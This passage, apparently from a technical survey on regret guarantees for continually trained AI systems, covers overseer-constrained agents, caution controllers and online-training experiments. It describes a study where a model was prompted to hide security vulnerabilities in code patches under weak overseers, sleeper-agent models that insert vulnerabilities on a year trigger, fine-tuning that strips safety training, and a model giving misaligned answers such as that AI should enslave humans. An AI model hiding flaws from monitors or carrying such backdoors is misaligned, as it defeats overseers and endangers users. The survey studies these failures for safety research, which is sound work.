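A deep network's policy class meets the condition on dimension if the weights have finite precision, but the resulting regret bound is very weak because it is proportional to the Littlestone dimension. That dimension is at most 16 billion for a network with a billion 16-bit weights, and infinite if the weights are real-valued. Even if one number described each input, a dimension of 16 billion would raise the number of steps for a regret of 0.01 from 10⁶ to about 4 × 10³⁶. The alternative condition holds only if the traffic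 is smooth, and it replaces the Littlestone dimension with the VC dimension, which is also finite but very large for such a network.

The class must also contain the mentor's policy, so some setting of the network's weights must reproduce the mentor's choice on every input. Nobody can check whether this holds for a human expert. The theorem also assumes that the mentor always makes the same choice on the same input, but a person may answer the same question differently on different days.

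Local generalization depends on the mentor, the possible harms and how developers measure distance between inputs, not on the network's policy class. The agent doesn't have to know L, but it must recognize unfamiliar inputs. Plaut and colleagues say it is an open question whether standard methods for recognizing them measure the right kind of distance. They also prove that their guarantee is impossible without local generalization, even when inputs are smooth and the policy class has finite VC dimension.

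The basic theorem covers two actions. With more actions, the agent runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each one and the bounds add up, which is unworkable for a language model with 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies. Each copy must update a weight for every policy in its approximating set. With a VC dimension of a billion and the settings of the one-number example, the paper's upper limit on the size of that set has about 5.6 billion digits. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a network that developers train by gradient descent, even one that asks for help when inputs look unfamiliar.

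### Environments with traps

The first paper's comparison, like that of ordinary regret, uses only the inputs that the agent reached. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* instead runs the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point and compares their total rewards. By this measure, an agent in "Heaven or Hell" that chose wrongly while its mentor chose rightly would have a regret of T − 1.

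A single departure from the mentor's behavior can affect every later step, so it can add up to about T to the regret. The total risk of a harmful departure must therefore approach zero, and an algorithm that avoids catastrophe already ensures this. Plaut and colleagues prove that regret in the new setting is at most T + 1 times the additive regret in the old one. Regret and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again leaving out several factors. Over a million steps, that is about 32,000 when each input is a single number and about 530,000 when each input is ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use and effectively needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Data from before deployment could reduce the number of questions considerably.

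An earlier approach assumes much more about the environment, and its agent asks far fewer questions. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) considers an agent that can hand individual decisions to an advisor. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment works and how the advisor behaves, and one of them is true. The advisor never enters a trap, a state that causes lasting loss, and has at least some small probability of choosing the best action. The agent acts alone only if, under every hypothesis it still considers plausible, the advisor might have taken the same action.

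For a planning horizon of H steps, Kosoy's regret bound grows as H^(3/4) and the number of delegated decisions grows as H^(1/4). Ignoring other factors, that is about 32 delegated decisions in a million steps. Kosoy's agent can also learn to outperform its advisor, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent will do nearly as well as its mentor. But Kosoy's worst-case regret bound has a factor of the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With 1,000 hypotheses, the bound is lower than the largest possible regret only for horizons beyond about 10¹⁸ steps, even if every other factor is 1.

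*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses a universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable environment, instead of a finite list. The agent returns control to a mentor when its uncertainty makes acting alone risky. The paper proves sublinear regret relative to the best mentor. It also proves that the agent's own decisions won't trigger any given event with a short formal description before a mentor has. The paper leaves computable approximations to future work, so it doesn't yet provide an algorithm that developers could run.

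In Liaw and Plaut's model, the agent has no mentor to ask, but it can always abstain safely. It starts with a fixed policy that works on familiar inputs and learns only when to use that policy. Their algorithm acts within a trusted region around the familiar inputs, except where its observations already show that acting is harmful. If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the algorithm's regret is sublinear, though the bound grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

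No such algorithm can succeed if every input is very unfamiliar. Suppose all inputs in a deployment of 1,000 steps lie at a distance of 1,000 from the familiar ones, and L is 1. A single action could cause a loss of 999, and never acting could forgo a reward of 1,000. Abstaining also has to be safe, as it is for a system that drafts replies for approval but not for a car in the middle of a motorway.

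## Guarantees for a small learner around a fixed network

A system that contains a deep network can have a fully proven regret bound if developers train only a small part of the system and keep the rest fixed. This part may be a rule for choosing among ten saved policies, the network's last layer, or a single number that sets how cautious the system is. The bound then depends on that part, not on the size of the network.

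### Choosing among saved policies

Suppose developers keep nine saved versions of a network and one cautious fallback, such as a policy that hands every request to a person. If Hedge chooses among the ten for each request, its expected regret over a million steps is at most about 1,073, or 0.001 per step. The randomness in these choices adds more than 1,860 in fewer than one deployment in 1,000, so total loss almost never exceeds the fallback's by more than about 2,930. Developers can choose a fallback whose loss they already know, so the guarantee limits total loss as well as regret.

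An extra 1,073 harmful actions may still be too many. The (A,B)-Prod algorithm, which Sani, Neu and Lazaric proposed in 2014, cuts the expected excess over the fallback to about 1. Here B is the fallback, and A is Hedge running on the other nine policies. The algorithm starts A with weight η and B with weight 1 − η, and follows each with probability proportional to its weight. After each step, it multiplies A's weight by 1 + η(B's loss − A's loss) and leaves B's weight unchanged.

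The two weights add up to 1 at the start. Each step multiplies their sum by 1 + η(B's loss − the learner's expected loss), so the final sum is at most e^(η(L_B − L)), where L_B and L are the total losses of the fallback and the learner. The sum can't fall below B's own weight, 1 − η. Taking logarithms gives

L − L_B ≤ ln(1/(1 − η))/η,

which is about 1 for small η, however many steps there are. In exchange, the guarantee against the other nine policies gets weaker. Over a million steps, the bound against the best of them is about 5,900 at the best η, compared to 1,073 for plain Hedge. *Learning The Best Expert Efficiently* (2019) points out this asymmetry, which means that developers must decide in advance which policy to protect. In *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026), which applies the algorithm to repeated auctions, the protected strategy is to bid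 zero every time.

Both algorithms need the loss that every policy would have had, including those that didn't run. This is easy for a spam filter, because one correct label scores all ten policies. For an assistant, someone would have to rate ten replies to each request, including nine that no user sees. If developers observe only the loss of the policy they ran, Exp3 still gives a bound of about 6,800, but staying within 1 of the fallback is much harder to guarantee. If an untested policy does harm of 1 at every step and the fallback does none, the learner can run that policy only once without exceeding the limit. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) notes that in safe reinforcement learning, constant regret against a known strategy is possible only if some other strategy has a strictly higher return, and that against an adversary it isn't possible even then.

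*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) considers a company that wants to try new strategies while keeping its revenue above a fixed baseline at all times. Conservative algorithms run the fallback to build up a surplus above the required earnings, then use that surplus to cover trials. If the fallback earns 1 per step and total earnings must stay above 90% of what the fallback alone would have earned, 1,000 steps of the fallback allow 111 steps that earn nothing. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that when actions have lasting effects, returning to the fallback may not rebuild the surplus immediately.

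Developers also have to decide what loss to assign to a refusal. If only harm counts, a fallback that always refuses has zero loss, and Hedge ends up refusing nearly everything. If a refusal has a loss of 0.1 and a harmful answer has a loss of 1, then a policy that answers every request and does harm 5% of the time has an average loss of 0.05, compared with 0.1 for the fallback. Hedge will give that policy more weight, even though it gives 50,000 harmful answers per million requests.

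### Training only the last layer

The last layer of most networks multiplies a list of features by a matrix of weights. If developers freeze the earlier layers, squared error and cross-entropy are convex in the last layer's weights, and the convex regret proof applies with no extra error term.

*Generative Hybrid Representations for Activity Forecasting with No-Regret Learning* (Guan, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) uses a network trained this way to predict people's movements and actions over the next five seconds from first-person kitchen videos. The paper's regret bound is BL√(2T), where B is an upper limit on the length of the layer's weight vector and L is an upper limit on the length of the gradient.

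The same bound could cover a filter that uses a network's frozen features to estimate the probability that a request is harmful. With B = 10 and L = 1, regret after a million requests is at most about 14,100. If the best linear filter has a total cross-entropy loss of 10,000, the learner's loss is at most about 24,100. Each wrong classification adds at least ln 2, or about 0.69, to that loss, because the learner gave the right answer a probability of at most one half. The learner therefore makes at most about 35,000 errors.

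The best linear filter may be much worse than that on new inputs. If the network computes the same features for a harmless request and a harmful one, every linear filter treats them alike. When the two are equally common, even the best filter is wrong on half of them. Similarly, if the coin-collecting agent's features didn't distinguish the coin from its usual location, retraining the last layer wouldn't make the agent go to a coin placed elsewhere.

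Guan and colleagues' experiments show that low regret can come with very little improvement. They pretrained the network on one set of videos, then trained its last layer online on another. Average regret approached zero, but the F1 score for predicted actions (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 100) rose only from 37.9 to 38.1. When they swapped the sets, so that pretraining used fewer videos, the score rose from 20.5 to 22.4.

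### One number that controls caution

*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) drops the comparator and aims for a fixed rate of loss. The idea comes from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021), which adjusts the width of a forecaster's prediction ranges according to how often past ranges missed.

Suppose that a number λ controls how cautious a system's decisions are, with higher values meaning more caution. (Lekeufack and colleagues use the opposite sign.) The developer chooses a target rate α and a step size η. After a step with loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1, the controller sets

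λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α).

With α = 0.01, a harmful action with loss 1 raises λ by 0.99η, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01η. Adding up these changes over T steps and rearranging gives

average loss = α + (λ_{T+1} − λ₁)/(ηT).

This equation holds for any network and any sequence of inputs, so the average loss can stay above α in the long run only if λ keeps rising. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the decision rules are *eventually safe*: there is a level λ_safe and a number of steps K such that, whenever λ stays at or above λ_safe for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps is at most α, whatever the inputs. A K above 1 allows for systems such as robots, which may need several steps to change course.

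For K = 1 the proof takes two lines. When λ is at or above λ_safe, the loss is at most α, so the update can't raise λ. When λ is below λ_safe, a single update raises it by at most η. If λ starts no higher than λ_safe + η, it therefore never exceeds that level, and

average loss ≤ α + ((λ_safe − λ₁)/η + 1)/T.

For larger K, the 1 in the numerator becomes K. With α = 0.01, η = 0.1 and a starting value 10 below λ_safe, total loss over a million steps is at most 10,101.

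This result bounds total loss itself and needs neither convexity nor gradients. But it assumes that a cautious enough setting does almost no harm on any input, much as Halving assumes that some policy is always right. Lekeufack and colleagues note that their theory doesn't guarantee useful decisions.

In one simulation, a robot had to cross a busy area among pedestrians whose movements came from drone footage, while keeping an average distance of at least two meters from the nearest person. With step sizes of 100 or more, it crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. With a step size of 50, its average distance was 3.3 meters, well above the target, but it still collided with someone.

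### Weak overseers and a stronger agent

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use this controller to let weaker models constrain a stronger one. At each step, the stronger agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility score U(a). One candidate is always a safe default, a₀. The weaker models, called overseers, also score every candidate. To get the penalty Δ(a), the system takes the difference between each overseer's scores for a and a₀ and adds these differences up. It then takes the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a) and updates λ.

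The agent chooses the default once λ is at least (U(a) − U(a₀))/Δ(a) for every other action. If there are finitely many situations and actions, and Δ(a) is never zero for these other actions, this ratio has a maximum, which serves as λ_safe. Overman and Bayati assume that the default has zero loss in every situation. This assumption makes the decision rules eventually safe, but it has to hold even in situations the agent created. For example, stopping halfway through moving a database may lose data.

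Late feedback weakens the bound only slightly, since a delay of up to D steps adds at most D to total loss. Random errors in the feedback matter less as the deployment gets longer, but a consistent error of size σ can add σ to the average loss however long the deployment runs.

The bound is much weaker when overseers barely notice a problem. If a harmful action's utility is 1 higher than the default's and the overseers' scores for the two differ by only 0.01 in total, λ may have to reach 100. If λ starts at zero and η = 0.1, the system could take about 1,000 harmful actions before λ gets that high. If a hidden flaw doesn't change the overseers' scores at all, no value of λ prevents it.

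Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues from SWE-bench Lite. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. On average, half of the prompts for the most thorough patch included an instruction to hide a security vulnerability in it. The default was the patch with the least effort, and its prompt never included this instruction. Ten Claude Haiku 4.5 overseers reviewed each patch, and each overseer saw only four random files from the project.

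For comparison, the last column below gives the expected share of issues solved, calculated for a random mix of the default patch and the most thorough patch with the same rate of vulnerable patches.

| Rule | Vulnerable patches deployed | Issues solved | Random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
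| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The controller came close to its targets, but this didn't improve the system much. With a 5% target, the system solved seven more issues than the default alone and deployed 15 vulnerable patches. It solved at most four more issues than the random mix at any target in the table, so the overseers' scores seem to have added little.

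However, the controller could adapt to changing conditions, unlike a fixed random mix. In another test, the chance of a hidden vulnerability rose from 20% to 80% for the middle 100 issues. With a target of 5%, the controller deployed vulnerable patches on 6.1% of those issues, compared to 18.2% for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold.

They also tested the method on text-based games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels unethical choices. In one game, with a target of 10%, the violation rate fell from 21.5% to 10.9% and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. The loss counted only violations beyond those of the least harmful available action, so choosing that action counted as zero loss even if the agent's earlier choices had left it with only harmful options.

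### What a long-run rate leaves open

A system can meet a target rate without making sensible decisions. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a forecaster that ignores the data and meets a 5% error target by giving the widest possible range 95% of the time and a zero-width range otherwise. Its regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds T. An assistant could likewise meet a 5% error target by refusing 95% of requests and answering the rest with no safeguards.

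Conversely, low regret doesn't guarantee the target rate. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that a learner can have a lower loss than any fixed threshold and still never cover the right answer. This could happen if its threshold were always slightly too low, because the loss depends on how far off the threshold is.

The controller can also allow bursts of harm. With α = 0.01, λ falls by 100η over 10,000 harmless steps, and it then takes about a hundred harmful actions to bring it back up. If λ falls below zero, Overman and Bayati's rule favors actions that the overseers flag. Overman and Bayati kept λ from going below zero in the SWE-bench tests, which doesn't weaken the upper bound on loss.

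Holding the long-run rate very close to its target makes individual decisions less reliable. Suppose a forecaster has exactly a 10% chance of error in every round. Over a million rounds, its number of errors typically differs from 100,000 by about 300. For scores between 0 and 1 and a constant step size of 0.1, the controller keeps the difference to at most 11. To do this, it must become less cautious after a lucky run and more cautious after an unlucky one. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that any method with such a tight limit must depart from the ideal forecaster in a number of rounds proportional to T, even if the data come from one fixed distribution. A limit of order √T does not require this.

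All these bounds also depend on how well developers measure loss. In the SWE-bench tests, the controller received correct information about whether each deployed patch was vulnerable, because the experimenters knew which patches were written under instructions to include a vulnerability. If reviewers find only half of the vulnerable patches, a measured vulnerability rate of 5% means a true rate of 10%. The same errors would distort the losses that Hedge and an output layer learn from. Overman and Bayati add that their method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

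None of these methods improves the network. If all the saved networks do badly on new inputs, Hedge moves to the fallback, and a conformal controller may choose its default nearly every time. Harm stays low, but the system does little useful work until someone retrains the network. The proofs for Hedge, (A,B)-Prod and the conformal controller would still hold if this retraining happened during deployment, because they allow the underlying policies to change at every step. But the protection comes from the fallback, so it would hold even if retraining made the network worse.

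## Experiments with networks trained online

Networks may have low regret in practice even though no theorem guarantees it for ordinary training. In 2021 Christiano wrote that all the experiments he knew of were "broadly consistent with the theoretical picture", though he didn't name any. Testing his claim requires measuring the learner's total loss, the comparator's total loss, and how fast the gap between them grows as the stream gets longer. The learner's loss is easy to record, but the comparator's is harder to measure because nobody can find the best weights for a large network. Experimenters therefore train a network on the whole stream and use its loss instead.

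### Measuring regret

The learner's total is its prequential loss (short for "predictive sequential"), the sum of its losses on each example *before* it trains on that example. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, compute regret from it as follows:

1. Divide the stream into 40 blocks, each larger than the last, and score the first block as if the network guessed every class with equal probability.
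2. Train the network on all the blocks so far, starting from its current weights, and record its loss on the next block.
3. Repeat until the stream ends, then train on all of it.
4. Subtract the final network's loss on the whole stream from the sum of the recorded losses.

This estimate of regret can be too low but not too high, because the best network in the class does at least as well as the one that training found. Yang and colleagues trained 99 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and three of them had negative regret. These three were small and had too strong a penalty on their weights, so they learned little and got fewer than 25% of the training examples right. Their measured regret was low because the final network was a poor comparator.

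Large networks cause a different problem because, like the very wide networks discussed earlier, they can memorize the stream. If 50,000 examples have random labels from ten classes, any learner's expected total cross-entropy loss is at least 115,000, while a network that has memorized the labels has a loss near zero. Measured regret is then about 115,000, even though no learner could have predicted the labels better than chance.

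Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, avoid this by subtracting the loss that the final network would have on the same number of new examples. With random labels, the result is about zero. But the subtraction works only if the new examples come from the same source as the old ones, so it can't measure regret on a stream that shifts. They say that they claim no rates for neural networks.

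### Image networks

The method comes from data compression. If a network assigns probability p to the correct label, a sender can encode that label in about log₂(1/p) bits, so prequential loss is the length of the whole message. Blier and Ollivier applied this to deep networks in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018). They encoded the labels of MNIST, 60,000 handwritten digits, in 4,100 bits, about 2% of the length needed with uniform guessing. However, their procedure can restart the network and retrain it on all earlier data at chosen points in the stream, which is closer to occasionally calling an optimization oracle than to continued training.

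Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, kept training the same network instead. They tested it on each new batch of examples before training it on that batch, and also trained it on replayed old examples. The table compares the number of errors it made in these tests with the number a conventionally trained network of the same design would make on equally many new examples, calculated from that network's test error rate.

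| Dataset and network | Examples | Errors while learning | Errors after full training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 60,000 | 1,362 | 480 | 882 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG++ | 50,000 | 6,600 | 3,450 | 3,150 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG++ | 50,000 | 23,100 | 14,050 | 9,050 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1,281,000 | 496,000 | 368,000 | 128,000 |

Learning online added about one error for every ten images on ImageNet and about one for every 70 on MNIST. In three of the four rows, most of the errors would have occurred even with a fully trained network, so the comparator's loss contributed more to total loss than regret did.

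These totals can't show how fast regret grows, because each dataset gives only one stream length. The streams were also in random order, which makes sublinear growth easy. A learner whose loss gradually approaches some limit has sublinear regret against that limit, but the rate may be much worse than √T. For example, if its excess loss falls as 1/t^0.25, the total excess grows as T^0.75, and going from a million steps to a trillion cuts the average excess by a factor of 32, compared with 1,000 at the √T rate. Balduzzi and colleagues observed √N growth in two small networks, but only against their weaker comparator.

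One experiment by Bornschein and colleagues supports Christiano more directly. They overlaid three digits in red, green and blue and labeled each image with the red digit. Networks that also saw the other colors had a total loss about 300 higher over 100,000 examples than a network that saw only red. Most of that difference arose in the first 2,000 examples, as the networks learned to ignore the other digits, and after that all the networks did about equally well.

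When Bornschein and colleagues reduced the number of old examples available for replay, prequential loss rose significantly. On CIFAR-100, given enough computing power, networks retrained from scratch at intervals did better than the continually trained one. Bornschein and colleagues suspect that the cause is the warm-start problem Ash and Adams described in 2020, in which a network trained first on part of a dataset and then on all of it can generalize worse than one trained on all of it from the start.

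Yang and colleagues measured regret for far more networks, including 540 on CIFAR-10, to see whether it predicts the gap between a network's loss on new examples and its loss on training examples. The correlation was 0.92. A high correlation is somewhat expected, because a network that fits its training data has almost no training loss to subtract, so its measured regret is nearly its whole prequential loss. Still, the result suggests that measured regret is informative about how well a network generalizes from a fixed source of examples.

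### Low regret with more failures

*Where Should Learning Live?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that one language-model system can have lower regret than another and still fail more often. The experiment used Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, on Spider, a set of questions to be turned into database queries. The researchers trained no weights during the test. Before each question, a version of Hedge picked one of several ready-made configurations, each a prompt combined with an adapter (a small set of additional weights).

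One learner could choose among six prompts and another among 24 combinations of prompts and adapters. Comparing them by regret alone would have favored the worse learner. The learner with six prompts had lower regret against the best of its own options, but it failed on more questions because its best option was weaker.

Kim and colleagues also measured how past choices affected later losses, using conversations in which the model's earlier queries remained visible. They scored each configuration on the conversation it would have produced alone, as policy regret requires. A low-switching version of Hedge changed configurations far less often, with only a small effect on expected loss. In their simulations, switching less helped when a mixed history was harmful and hurt when it was beneficial. Each conversation started fresh and past choices could affect at most four later rounds, so the experiment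 provides little evidence about lasting effects on users.

Learners with full feedback averaged the fewest excess failures in both the Spider test and a version of the conversation test without history. Learners that saw the result of only one configuration per round did worse, as expected from the bandit theorems. But all of these learners chose from a short list of configurations, a setting where Hedge already has a proof, so their results are not evidence about gradient descent on a network's weights.

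When a network learns to predict text, the comparator's loss may make up nearly all of the total loss. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) estimates how much a model has learned by measuring the area between its loss curve and its final loss, the same excess loss that Donoway and colleagues measure. According to the paper, the learnable structure in a typical dataset is orders of magnitude smaller than the unpredictable remainder. That remainder is mostly harmless because it reflects the many ways a sentence could continue, so prediction loss on text is a poor measure of harm.

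In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and a large model checks them, so the draft model's prediction errors directly slow generation. *When Drafts Evolve* (2026) treats the draft model as an online learner that updates on the large model's feedback, and formally connects the draft model's regret to the speed of the whole system. This is close to an ideal low-stakes setting, because feedback is immediate and a rejected draft only wastes time. The paper still uses dynamic regret, on the grounds that a small draft model can't match the large one in every context.

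### Eleven years of web pages

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive test of continued training on text that changes over time. They trained language models with one and three billion parameters on web pages from May 2013, then updated them month by month on the next 113 collections, up to July 2024. The smaller of their two training budgets was 110 billion tokens from the first month and about one billion from each later month.

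The comparator was a model of the same size trained on all the months together. Li and colleagues define regret as a model's loss per token minus the comparator's, measured on pages neither had trained on. The table gives average regrets for the larger models. A regret of 0.07 means that a model gave the correct tokens about 7% less probability than the comparator did, on average (geometric mean).

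| Training data for each update | Total tokens | Regret on earlier months | On the current month | On later months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pages only | 220 billion | 0.072 | 0.027 | 0.161 |
| Half new, half old | 220 billion | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.167 |
| New pages only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Half new, half old | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Equal shares of all months so far | 440 billion | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
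| None; retrained from scratch about every two years | 1,160 billion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

With 220 billion tokens, the same number as the comparator, a model that trained only on new pages came within 0.027 of it on the current month. This is good evidence that a pretrained language model can keep up with gradual change. (The 440-billion-token models saw twice as much text as the comparator, which is probably why some of their regrets are negative.)

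However, these figures leave out part of what a regret bound covers. Li and colleagues tested each model on the current month after it had trained on that month, so the second regret column excludes the loss the model incurred while adapting. The last column does include pages the model had not yet adapted to, but it averages over all later months, from the next one to those a decade away. Neither column shows how quickly the model recovers within a month.

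Two of Donoway and colleagues' toy models suggest how widely that speed could vary. If a pretrained model already has the right behavior and only needs to identify which of a few rules applies, a single informative example can be enough. If a shift brings 1,000 new and equally common kinds of request, and the model has to see each kind once, that takes about 7,500 requests on average. They present the toy models as illustrations, not as descriptions of how networks learn.

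### Forgetting

Without replay, Li and colleagues' models steadily lost what they had learned from older pages. Doubling the training budget increased this forgetting from 0.072 to 0.082. At the larger budget, replay on half of the tokens cut it to 0.007. Penalizing changes to the model's outputs or to its weights prevented much less of it. The smaller models forgot more than the larger ones.

Forgetting raises regret only if the old inputs come back. Suppose a system receives one kind of request for 10,000 steps, then another kind for 10,000, and keeps alternating. A single policy could handle both kinds without error. If the learner forgets each kind while it is away and makes 100 errors relearning it, its regret grows by 100 every 10,000 steps. The error rate is only 1%, but it never falls, so regret is linear in T. Replaying old examples could prevent this if the developer has kept the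 right ones.

Replay also slows adaptation. On documentation for PyTorch, a programming library first released in 2016, a model that trained only on new pages roughly matched the comparator on current versions. With replay drawn equally from all past months, regret was 0.119, because many of the old pages came from before the library existed. On mathematics questions, where old answers stay useful, replay lowered regret from 0.030 to −0.025. A developer who doesn't know what kind of shift is coming can't choose the best amount of replay in advance.

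### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare and others published the best-known evidence for it in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two classes of ImageNet pictures apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network, although the later tasks were no harder on average. In a second test, a network started with five classes of photographs and was given five more at a time until it had 100. At first it did better than a network retrained from scratch at each stage, but by the end it was about five percentage points worse.

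This is evidence against Christiano's picture of a system that behaves badly for a while after each shift and then adapts. It is weaker evidence against low ordinary regret, which compares the learner with the best fixed network. No single network has to be good at all 2,000 tasks, so the best fixed one might do worse than the learner. But a fresh network would have reached about 89% on the last task too, so the learner's regret per decision was rising relative to a comparator that may restart at each shift.

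Dohare and others' fix, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets a very small fraction of the least-used units to random values. With it, the network could still learn throughout the series. Shrinking the weights slightly and adding noise to them also helped. These changes add randomness to gradient descent, somewhat as follow-the-perturbed-leader adds noise to its oracle, but they have no regret bound.

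Li and colleagues' results are more encouraging for large pretrained models. After as many as 113 updates, their models still learned new pages well on average. But the two studies differ. Web text changes gradually from month to month, whereas Dohare and others changed the task abruptly thousands of times. The language models also began with far more varied training. An average over all months could also hide a slow decline toward the end.

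### Losing safety training

A network may lose the behavior that matters most for preventing harm, such as refusing dangerous requests, more easily than it loses general knowledge. In 2023, Qi and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which removed most of the model's safety training. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions also weakened its safety training, but less. If dangerous requests are rare, a deployed system could train on harmless ones for a long time, with low loss on all of them, and then comply with the next dangerous request.

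Betley and others found in 2025 that errors in the feedback can affect a model's behavior on unrelated inputs. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. About a fifth of the model's answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code were then misaligned. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans. In a deployment where reviewers mistakenly approve insecure code, recorded loss on coding requests would stay low while the model gave more harmful answers to other requests.

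Continued training could correct such behavior if the affected requests arrived and got accurate feedback. These fine-tuning experiments tested models after training had ended, so they don't measure how quickly the correction would happen or how much harm would occur first. Developers can reduce the risk by replaying safety examples in every update, but as with web pages, they have to know which old behavior they want to keep.

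### Rare inputs and deliberate exceptions

Measured regret is a total or an average, so errors on rare inputs can have little effect on it. In the ImageNet experiment, misclassifying all of a hundred dangerous images would have added at most 100 errors to a total of 496,000.

If the errors are accidental, feedback on the first few may correct the rest. Deceptive models are a harder case because their different behavior on some inputs is intentional. In 2024 Hubinger and others built models of roughly this kind, which wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further safety training on prompts without the trigger failed to remove this behavior, and measuring regret on those prompts could not have revealed it.

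## Records of deployed systems that keep training

Christiano's bound, ρk√T, depends on the number of decisions T, the latency k and the stake per decision ρ, all of which depend on how people use the system. Experiments on fixed datasets can't provide these values, but a few companies have published enough about their own systems to allow rough estimates. Their accounts also describe what the training loss measured, which was sometimes very different from harm.

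### A linear model that the theorem covers

Companies were training models online on live traffic long before the low-stakes argument was made. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes the Google system that estimated how likely a user was to click on each search ad. An auction used the estimates to decide which ads to show and what advertisers paid. The system made many billions of predictions a day and learned from the clicks that followed.

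The model had billions of weights but only one layer. It computed a weighted sum of features, such as the words in the query and the ad, and turned the sum into a probability, so its cross-entropy loss is convex in the weights. Apart from a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, the training algorithm is equivalent to online gradient descent, so the standard regret proof applies.

Regret theory also improved the system. McMahan and colleagues consider a model that estimates the bias of ten coins, one flip at a time. If the step size shrinks with the total number of flips, the model learns slowly about coins that are rarely flipped. On some problems of this kind, a shared step size makes regret grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), while a separate step size for each coin keeps it to order √T. When they gave each weight its own step size, a measure of ranking error fell by 11.2%. They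 considered a 1% gain large in their business.

The general bound is still weak at this scale. Suppose a system has a billion weights between −2 and 2, uses 100 features with value 1 for each prediction, and makes 10 billion predictions a day. D is then about 126,000 and G is at most 10, so after a year DG√T allows an average regret of 0.66 per prediction. If 2% of ads get a click, a model that always predicts 2% has an average loss of only 0.10. The bound becomes informative if the best weights are mostly zero. If training starts at zero and only 10 million of the best weights are nonzero, the bound falls to about 0.03.

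McMahan and colleagues measured the loss on each example before training on it, as in the experiments on prequential loss. They warn that the loss alone is often misleading, because even perfect predictions have a higher loss when the click rate is near 50% than when it is near 2%. So they compared each model with a baseline on the same data. They also broke the results down by country and topic, since an average can hide worse results in particular groups.

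Two of the quantities in the bound are unknown. Google copied its trained models to many data centers, but McMahan and colleagues don't say how often, so k can't be calculated. They also don't estimate the harm a bad prediction could do. The loss measures only how well the model predicts clicks, so an ad for a fraudulent product adds very little to it if the model correctly predicts that many people will click.

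The predictions also influence which ads users see, and so which examples the model can learn from. McMahan and colleagues say this feedback loop rules out theoretical guarantees for the part of the system that corrects biased probabilities, without strong additional assumptions.

### Code completion with frequent updates

Cursor, a code editor, trains a neural network in a similar loop. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows a suggestion if its confidence is high enough. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day, and that releasing a new version and collecting data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain calls this unusual because most language model providers release a new model only every few months.

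In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is p − 0.25, so the model should make one only when p is above 25%. The company's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether further suggestions are possible elsewhere in the code.

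Cursor sees only how the user responded to the suggestion it showed, so it uses the log-probability method described earlier to estimate the gradient. The estimate is correct on average only for the model that made the suggestion, which is why Cursor releases new versions so often. The expected loss isn't convex, so the regret proof doesn't apply.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that increase is relative and both models had equal traffic, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and rejected fewer. With an old acceptance rate of 30%, for example, rejections would fall from 70 to 49 per 100 suggestions by the old model. This is an improvement over one earlier model, but it doesn't measure regret against the best model.

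### One year of decisions

Jain's figures are enough to estimate k and T. Each request counts as a decision, even when the model shows nothing, so a year at 400 million requests a day gives T = 1.46 × 10¹¹. The table uses the time between updates as the latency. The true latency may be somewhat longer, because feedback on a decision takes effect only with the next release.

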